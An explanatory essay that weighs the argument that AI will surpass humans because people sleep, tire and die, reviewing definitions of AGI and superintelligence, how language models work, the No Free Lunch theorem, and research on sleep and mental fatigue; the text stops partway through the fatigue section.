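# Will AI surpass human intelligence across the board? How to judge the argument from human physical limits

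## The claim and what it takes to judge it

The argument from human physical limits is a common reason for expecting artificial intelligence (AI) to overtake human intelligence. In its everyday form, the argument is that people have to sleep, get tired, grow old and die, while computers can work day and night, so computers will sooner or later be better than people at everything.

Few would dispute that computers don't need sleep. Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?*, an explainer for the general public, lists the ability to "work continuously without the need for sleep" among computers' advantages, along with better memories and freedom from mathematical errors. It concludes only that these advantages make computers better at some goals, such as sorting large amounts of data, while people cope more readily with unfamiliar situations. Its timeline of milestones ends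 in 2020, and its picture of AI as mostly a set of specialised tools is out of date. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, drew the far stronger conclusion that AI systems will probably be able to outperform people significantly in any endeavour. One of his reasons was that they can process thousands of inputs at once "without needing sleep or losing willpower".

### Where the argument comes from

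The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of the argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and expected that they would soon outstrip human powers. He noted that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. Turing brought in their freedom from death only after assuming that machines can think.

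Fourteen years later, the statistician I. J. Good published an argument that does not depend on stamina. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that computers would probably send pulses about a million times faster than the brain does, but he still expected that an ultraintelligent machine would have to carry out many operations in parallel, most likely with "vast artificial neural circuitry".

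The best-known modern version of the bodily comparison comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* includes an extract in which he observes that brains tire after a few hours of work and begin to decay after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. Bostrom did not treat this as proof of superior intelligence. In his 2014 article *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that machines already had superhuman "strength, speed and stamina" and would one day have superhuman intelligence as well. The routes he described to superhuman intelligence include borrowing principles from the brain, working out intelligence mathematically, and scanning a brain to run a copy of it, and none of them relies on computers needing no rest.

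### The argument in premises

Written out in steps, the everyday argument looks like this:

1. Biology limits human thinking: people sleep, tire, age and die.
2. Machines do not have these limits.
3. Machines can match humans at each kind of task that takes thought.
4. Therefore machines will surpass humans at all of these tasks.

Premises 1 and 2 are roughly true, although machines have limits too, such as their need for power and the wear on their parts. Together, these premises show that a machine that can do a task can keep doing it when a person would have to stop. Premise 3 is about whether the machine can do the task at all, which doesn't depend on sleep. A program whose method fails on some kind of problem will still fail on it when run overnight.

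Hendrycks illustrates the rivalry with the American legend of John Henry, a labourer who raced a steam-powered machine at drilling holes into a mountainside, won, and died of the strain. The machine's endurance mattered because it could already drill; running longer would not have given it new abilities. Hendrycks attaches the same condition to his own argument when he writes that computers often pass people almost immediately "once their software becomes capable of performing a task". His example is the board game Go, at which programs struggled for years to match human players, then quickly surpassed them.

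Running continuously gives a program more time to practise, but that helps only if it has a learning method that works for the task. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started with only the rules of chess and played itself millions of times an hour, which no person could do. By Hendrycks's account, it was beating typical human players after two hours. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, could also run all night, but it could have run for twenty years without learning Go because it was built only for chess. Premise 3 requires working learning methods for every kind of task, including many that lack the fixed rules and clear winners of a board game.

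Premise 3 therefore needs support of its own. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, offered a one-sentence case for it in a speech in Toronto, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* reported. The brain is a biological computer, he said, so why should a digital computer not do the same things? As it stands this is an appeal to intuition. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already worked it out as two arguments:

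- **Emulation.** The brain is a machine. People will eventually be able to simulate that machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The simulation would then be an AI of human level.
- **Evolution.** Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or any intelligence to begin with. Engineers, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

One can resist the emulation argument by denying that the brain is purely mechanical, or that anyone will ever manage to simulate it. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued instead that a system might reproduce human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, which is reasonable here because premise 3 concerns what machines can do, not whether they experience anything. One can resist the evolutionary argument by suggesting that evolution needed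 enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers thought the balance still clearly favoured the possibility of AI. Even if he is right, both arguments concern what some machine could do, not how to design it. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Even if premise 3 is true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a machine could match human intelligence without surpassing it. A machine with the talent of an average mathematician and no need for sleep would produce a lot of average mathematics. Chalmers likewise treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a system is not more intelligent just because it is faster. To get from matching to surpassing, he adds two premises. The "extension" premise is that people will soon improve on the first human-level AI if they built it by a method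 that can be improved. Machine learning probably qualifies. Brain emulation alone may not, since copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. The "amplification" premise is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one.

Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most promising target for opponents. Suppose that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a gain of only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement levels off at about 21%, because 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21. Each generation could therefore improve on the last forever without intelligence rising far above where it started. If each generation instead gained a steady 10%, intelligence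 on the same scale would double about every seven generations. Machines that never tire would go through either series faster, but their speed would not raise the limit in the first.

### How current AI systems work

In 2026 the dispute is mostly about large language models and the systems developers build around them. These models are **neural networks**, programs loosely inspired by the brain and made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called **weights**, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome on. What a network can do depends on its layout and the values of its weights. A large model has many billions of weights.

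A language model handles text as a sequence of **tokens**, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each represented as a number. Given a sequence, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model writes long answers, computer programs and mathematical proofs this way.

The first and largest stage of training is **pretraining**. Developers run the network over an enormous collection of text and have it predict each next token. A standard measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. The training program calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.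 After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any kind of text, which takes a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning.

Further training follows, much of it by **reinforcement learning**. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs correctly. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about an international scientific assessment, gains in ability increasingly come from refinements made after the initial training.

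A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and any number of copies can run at once from the same weights. Any information the model uses beyond its training must fit into the **context window**, the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can process at one time. This matters for the argument from tirelessness because people who work longer hours usually get better at the work, while a model with fixed weights is the same in its thousandth hour of use as in its first, apart from any notes or documents in its context window, until its developers train it again.

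An **agent** is a model that acts through software tools in a loop. The model issues a command, such as a search or an instruction to run a program. The software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses its next step. The everyday claim applies most directly to agents, since they can work for hours without a person at the keyboard. Researchers use **benchmarks**, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to compare systems with one another or with people. A high score is good evidence of skill at similar tasks and weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

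### Whether machines can, whether they will, and when

The everyday argument moves from what machines "can" do in premise 3 to what they "will" do in the conclusion. People often treat whether machines can surpass human intelligence, whether they will, and when as a single question.

Whether machines *will* surpass humans depends on events and choices as well as on whether they *can*, which is a matter of physics, mathematics and the nature of intelligence. Chalmers allows for this difference by adding "absent defeaters" to each of his premises. By defeaters he means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Bostrom likewise allows that some other dangerous technology might destroy humanity first. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence,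 AI expert says* describes one attempt at prevention, a petition from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than every human at essentially all cognitive tasks.

*When* is a question about rates of progress, and a wrong date refutes neither of the other claims. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. None did, which counts against his estimate of the pace but is little evidence about whether such a machine is possible. The ability to work without rest is more clearly relevant to timing, because if AI systems can do useful AI research, their long hours could bring the date forward.

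The first step in judging the claim is to settle which tasks count as "across the board" and which humans the machine must beat, because surpassing a typical adult is much easier than surpassing the best expert in every field. After Chalmers gave his argument as a talk in 2009, a critic at the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) objected that he had refused to define the levels of AI it referred to; the written version does define them. Testing premises 1 and 2 requires measuring how far the body limits human thinking and how much extra work a machine gains by never resting. The three main objections to premise 3 are that machines need far more experience than people to learn the same things, that general intelligence requires a body, and that physics or mathematics stops machines short of the human level. Comparisons between current systems and people show how much of premise 3 is already true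 in practice. It makes sense to estimate whether and when machines will surpass humans at everything only after getting these results.

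## Deciding what "across the board" means

A pocket calculator multiplies better than any human, but nobody concludes from this that machines have surpassed human intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to perform or learn a wide range of tasks, and people disagree about how wide the range has to be. Whether a machine has surpassed humans "across the board" depends on which tasks count, which humans it is compared with, and whether the test measures what a system can already do or how well it learns.

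*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) surveys definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. The definitions differ in whether they cover all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. They also differ in whether the system must be able to do the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, which makes eight kinds of definition. The comparison group can vary too, and could be a typical adult, the best expert in each field or a large organisation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one definition under which only systems that beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill count as AGI.

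### Counting every task a computer could set

The broadest choice is to count every task that a computer program could describe. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

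- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. In one simple example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads.
- E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
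- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

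There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. IQ tests also reward this preference when they count 10 as the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, although a complicated formula could give 58.

Specialized agents score badly on this measure. Suppose an agent earns the full reward in one environment that takes 30 bits to describe, and nothing in any other. Its score is 2^(−30), about one billionth. An agent that earns a tenth of the reward in a 5-bit environment scores at least 0.1 ÷ 32, or about 0.003. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

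No computer can calculate Υ exactly, because no computer can calculate K for every string of symbols. If a program could, a programmer could use it in a short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That short program might be only a few thousand bits long. Since it would be a description of the string, the string's complexity would be a few thousand bits at most, which contradicts its having a complexity above a million. Practical tests can therefore only approximate Υ, for instance by trying an agent in a random sample of environments. The choice of reference computer can also change how two agents rank, although Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines.

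The agent with the highest possible Υ is a theoretical design called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with events so far, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is not computable either, so nobody can build it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, treats AIXI as the end point that real systems can approach but never reach.

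Υ is a poor guide to whether a machine has surpassed people in the everyday sense. Legg and Hutter noted that much of the human brain processes sensory information, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might already have more universal intelligence than a person. A machine could score higher than people on Υ by excelling in simple abstract environments, yet be no use for office work.

### Measuring learning instead of skill

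Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejected a single absolute scale. He argued for comparing machines with people on tasks that matter to people, and for measuring how efficiently a system learns instead of how skilled it is. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which a tester has to measure over a stated range of tasks while allowing for three things:

- **Priors** are what the system knows before it starts, including anything its developers built in.
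- **Experience** is the practice and data it gets.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the test situations differ from the ones it practised on.

If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

Chollet did not judge intelligence by skill alone because developers can produce skill with enough training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet argued that with unlimited data, even a program that looks up the most similar past situation and copies the response could master any video game.

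His formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In training, the system tries the task, receives feedback and produces improved versions of the skill program. In the evaluation, the last version faces new situations without the system's help. For a game-playing network, the training method is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. This distinction is harder to apply to today's language models, since a model with fixed weights can still learn a new task from examples in its context window.

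A fair comparison also requires people and AI to start with the same knowledge. Chollet proposed tests that assume only what people seem to know from birth, such as small numbers, basic geometry, and the fact that objects persist and some things act towards goals. He built a set of visual puzzles called ARC on this principle.

This definition affects the argument from tirelessness. Suppose a person reaches a certain standard at a card game after 20 games, and a machine reaches it after two million, all played in one night. The two are equally skilled, but Chollet would rate the person as far more intelligent at learning the game. Playing all night gave the machine more experience but did not make it learn more efficiently.

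*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. Chollet did not present his definition as the only valid one. Someone who wants to know whether machines can do people's work better than people do also has to consider how skilled the machines are, even if they learned inefficiently.

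### Comparing machines with people

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate systems on performance and on generality. They call a system general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Above level 0, which means no AI, there are five levels of performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
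| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The word "skilled" sets a much higher standard. Most adults cannot translate a contract from Hungarian into English at all, so almost any attempt would beat the median adult. To beat the median skilled adult, an AI would have to outperform a working translator.

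According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues accept that physical abilities make a system more general but do not require them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five degrees of generality, because Morris and colleagues class every system as either narrow or general. With only two labels, a system that can do half of all office tasks could get the same label as a far more general one that can do nearly all of them.

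Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used a points score. They define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To make this measurable, they took ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

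| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are more useful for showing how the method works than for judging current AI. They show an uneven, or "jagged", ability profile, in which a system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, such as what a user had told it the day before. Superhuman ability elsewhere cannot make up for such a gap, because no ability can earn more than 10 points.

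The total can still mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this by using averages with an adjustable exponent, p, which controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Each average is calculated by dividing each score by 10, raising it to the power p, averaging the ten results and raising that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = 0.5, it gets about 49%. As p approaches 0, its score falls to 0%, because it scored zero on one of the ten abilities. The same test results can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on the choice of p.

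*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the ability to act autonomously and do not say whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system might therefore answer every test question correctly and still be unable to run a project.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a system on ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result is a profile, with no total score, showing what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half the sample on each. One at the 99th percentile on all ten does at least as well as almost everyone in the sample, though the sample may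 include no leading physicists or novelists. This is the clearest of these methods for judging the everyday claim, because it shows both where a system falls short and whom it beats.

### The bar for superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar by comparing the system with organisations instead of individuals. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It would also have to be faster, perhaps ten times or more. At ten times the speed, it would have to do better in about a year than 20,000 experts could in ten.

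The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues added this condition because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the standard a machine has to meet. At the extreme, the experts could build a superintelligence themselves and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever surpass them. They also consider defining superintelligence as the point at which adding a large group of humans no longer improves the system's results. They reject this definition partly because people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

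This bar is well above AGI. A machine that only matched leading experts in every field would not count as a superintelligence here. But no individual could match its range, so many people would say that it had surpassed humans across the board.

### The dispute over whether humans are general

All these definitions except Legg and Hutter's take humans as the model of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, disputed this assumption on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he argued human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot search through enough possible moves or hold enough in memory.

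Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains are general in the way a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is general, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

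The two men disagreed less about current systems. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both thought these systems were not at human level, and that Hassabis called them "nowhere near" it.

LeCun and three co-authors developed his case in a February 2026 paper (Goldfeder et al.). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, is good at chess only by human standards, and that people cannot echolocate as some animals do. They answer Hassabis that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

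They are right that the Turing machine argument proves too little. With unlimited time and memory, the chip in a washing machine could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis's point about inventions is better evidence because it concerns what people have done under real limits.

Chollet had already described a position between the two, in which human intelligence is broader than the tasks that shaped its evolution but narrow compared with the set of all possible problems. He compared it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they are useless on the surface of Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but much worse at finding the longest route, and they can hardly handle puzzles in four dimensions.

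The claim that AI will surpass humans is about things people do, so LeCun's argument is no reason to doubt it. If anything, his argument makes the claim easier to believe, because a specialised and limited human mind should be easier to surpass.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of learning useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. This target is at least as demanding as the everyday claim, except that a system must be able to learn each task rather than already be good at it.

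They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, and Hendrycks and colleagues' inconsistent because human cognition is not truly general. They consider OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing. The inconsistency objection is mostly about the word "general", because a system that met Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would be just as capable under another name. The critics' own proposal is also somewhat hard to assess, because someone still has to choose which tasks to teach, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

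Measuring how fast a system learns also gives different results from Chollet's measure of efficiency. AlphaZero learned chess in little time but needed far more games than a person does. Computers' speed and ability to run without rest give them an advantage if learning is measured by time, but not if it is measured by the amount of experience needed.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows

Both sides brought up the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search, such as looking for the highest value of an unknown function. Take a finite set of inputs, a finite set of possible values, and every function f that assigns a value to each input. For any two search algorithms a and b that never try the same input twice, and for any number of tries m:

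Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), where both sums run over every function f

Here d is any sequence of values that a search might find, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a finds exactly that sequence in m tries on function f. If all functions count equally, any two algorithms, including random search, do equally well on average by any measure that depends only on the values they find. Wolpert had proved a similar result in 1996 for learning from examples. In that setting, every learner has the same average error rate, taken over all functions, on cases it has not seen.

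For example, four boxes that each contain a 0 or a 1 have 16 possible arrangements. A learner opens three boxes and finds a 1 in each. Only two of the 16 arrangements fit, one with a 1 in the last box and one with a 0. If all the arrangements are equally likely, the three open boxes give no information about the last one, and either guess is right half the time.

Real datasets are highly compressible, whereas almost no data drawn uniformly at random can be compressed much, as Goldblum and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in a million strings of a given length have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Photographs, texts and recordings routinely shrink by thousands of bits or more because they are full of patterns.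 Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, which suits them to this kind of data.

The theorem therefore gives LeCun's side less support than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. They use it to argue that intelligence over all computable tasks is infeasible. But Legg and Hutter's measure does not weight all environments equally, so the theorem's condition does not hold for it, and an agent can score far better than chance. AIXI is impossible to build, but that is because it cannot be computed.

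Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to argue that specialised systems will beat general ones. That does not follow for real tasks, which share much of their structure. Their stronger argument is that a system with finite energy has almost nothing left for each task if it spreads its effort over infinitely many. But the list of human tasks is finite, and what a system learns from one task may help with the next. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share structure and harm it when they compete. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, shows how well a specialised system can do, but one success does not settle which approach is better.

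The theorem shows that any learner needs assumptions that suit its problems. This applies to brains as much as to machines, so it gives no reason to expect machines to stop below the human level.

### One system under four definitions

A hypothetical AI system proves theorems better than any mathematician. It does all other desk work, including learning new procedures, about as well as the median skilled adult, and it passes the tests for all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. When it controls a household robot, it breaks dishes and cannot fold a shirt, and it barely improves with practice.

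| Definition | Does housework count? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Passes with 100% |
| Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues | Not required | Competent AGI, and superhuman in the narrow field of mathematics |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues | Yes | Fails, because it cannot learn to beat people at housework |
| Superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues | Yes, as a field of human activity | Fails, and would fail without the housework, because its other desk work is not superhuman |

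Failing at housework doesn't in itself lose the system points under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they dropped six physical or sensory domains from the model of human abilities they adapted. The reason for the failure still matters, though, because their visual tests include working out how a zipper should move to close a suitcase. A robot would lose points if it couldn't work out where the zipper should go, but not if it fumbled because its gripper was clumsy.

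One of the verdicts also depends on how quickly the robot can learn. Suppose it still broke dishes today but could learn to do any household job better than people after an afternoon's practice. Housework would then no longer count against calling it a superhuman adaptable intelligence. Chollet's measure can't be applied until someone finds out how much practice the system needs for each task.

In everyday use, "better than people at everything" includes housework, and it includes the work of the best people as well as typical ones. A system that falls short on either has not surpassed humans across the board in this sense. Because many definitions leave out physical work, it is clearer to judge cognitive tasks and all tasks separately. Whether physical tasks require a body is a further question.

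### Common errors

The most common error is changing the comparison group midway through an argument. An enthusiast might note that a model beats the typical adult on a law exam and conclude that it can replace the best lawyers. A sceptic might require a system to match ordinary people, then the greatest living mathematician once it does, and then the whole mathematical profession. This is easy to do by accident. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as the level of the median human and equate it with the Competent level of Morris and colleagues, which refers to the median *skilled* adult.

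A related error is to combine the best abilities of many people into one imaginary opponent. No human is the best in the world at chess, surgery and poetry, so a machine that fails to beat the best human at each task may still be more capable than any individual. Enthusiasts make the same mistake with machines when they add up the achievements of a chess engine, a protein-folding program and a language model. These achievements might show that AI as a field surpasses people at many tasks, but not that any single system does.

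People also change the standard over time. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. Some writers already call current systems AGI. Changing a test is reasonable when it turns out to measure the wrong thing. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that playing chess well took the full range of human reasoning, but Deep Blue later won with a method useless for most other tasks. Changing a test only because a machine has passed it is unfair. The best protection against this is to set the tasks, the comparison group and the passing score before seeing the results.

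Tests can also give the two sides different tools. A model with a search engine and a calculator may beat a person who has neither, but the result would be weak evidence of which is more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, since that is how people use it, and giving the human participants access to the same external tools.

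## Measuring the physical limits of human thinking

Few people would deny premise 1 of the everyday argument, that biology limits human thinking, but the limits differ greatly in size and in how well researchers have measured them. Sleep researchers can say fairly precisely how lost sleep affects attention, but estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

### Sleep

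Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, tested whether people can get used to sleeping less. They kept 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Some were randomly assigned to spend 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and the rest went three nights without sleep. Every two hours during the day, participants took a ten-minute attention test, in which a lapse meant taking more than half a second to respond. They also did memory and arithmetic tasks.

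The 4-hour and 6-hour groups got worse at every task as the days went by. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary by a company that sells scheduling software, reports that after two weeks the 6-hour group had about as many lapses as people who had missed one night of sleep, and the 4-hour group about as many as people who had missed two. The 8-hour group hardly changed. Participants on short sleep rated themselves sleepier at first, but their ratings then levelled off while their performance kept falling, so they were largely unaware of how impaired they had become.

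Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses rose almost linearly with the total time spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone who is awake for 18 hours a day exceeds this limit by about 2.2 hours daily, or 30 hours in two weeks. Someone who skips one night's sleep has been awake for about 40 hours by the next bedtime, about 24 hours over the limit. The two totals are close, which fits the similar number of lapses in the two cases. The limit is an average, and individual limits varied by several hours.

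Belenky and colleagues (2003), in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, gave 66 volunteers 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed a night for a week. The 3-hour group's performance declined all week, whereas the 5-hour and 7-hour groups got slower and then levelled off. These two groups did not return to their starting level after three nights of 8 hours. The two experiments produced different results on whether moderately short sleep causes steady decline, but neither showed people adapting to it without a loss.

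Most of these tests measure alertness and simple mental work, not originality or judgement. Banks and Dinges report in *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* that short sleep also slows working memory and makes people more likely to persist with the same line of thought.

Why brains need sleep is less clear. One explanation is that sleep consolidates memories. The hippocampus, which records recent experiences, replays patterns of activity from the day during sleep, and this seems to help other brain regions store those experiences long term. Another explanation is the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis of neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli. They propose that learning strengthens synapses, the connections between neurons, during the day, and that sleep weakens them overall to save energy and make room for new learning.

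A third explanation is that sleep clears waste from the brain. According to *Sleep as the Foundation of Brain Health*, fluid flows through channels around the blood vessels and carries it away, mostly during deep sleep. In animals, the spaces between brain cells grew by 60% during sleep.

Miao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia*, found the opposite in mice. They injected a fluorescent dye deep in the brain and recorded how much of it reached the frontal cortex. From the rate at which the dye spreads, they calculated how much should have arrived if none had left the brain, and counted the shortfall as clearance. In mice given salt water instead of an anaesthetic, clearance was 70–80% by the time the dye peaked. It was much lower under three anaesthetics, and lower in sleeping mice than in mice kept awake. Earlier experimenters had seen more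 dye enter sleeping brains and concluded that fluid was flowing faster, but Miao and colleagues pointed out that dye also builds up when it leaves more slowly.

Their experiments used male mice and a small dye molecule, and larger molecules may behave differently. The hypothesis that sleep cleans the brain also still has support. *From run-to-failure to condition-based care* describes a 2025 experiment by Hauglund and colleagues, who found that slow pulses in the width of blood vessels push fluid through the brain during sleep. *Glymphatic Dysfunction Across Neurological Disorders*, a 2026 review, still reports faster clearance during sleep. A machine loses nothing by going without sleep if sleep is mainly for cleaning, but sleep is part of how people learn if it is mainly for memory.

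### Fatigue

Mental performance also declines within a waking day. Antonius Wiehler and colleagues (2022) had volunteers spend about six hours on either hard or easy versions of the same mental tasks. They scanned the volunteers' brains with magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates the concentration of chemicals in living tissue. *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance* (Möller, 2022) reports that the hard-task group had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which people rely on for planning and self-control. The groups did not differ in a visual region used for comparison. By the end of the day, the hard-task group also leaned more towards quick and easy rewards.

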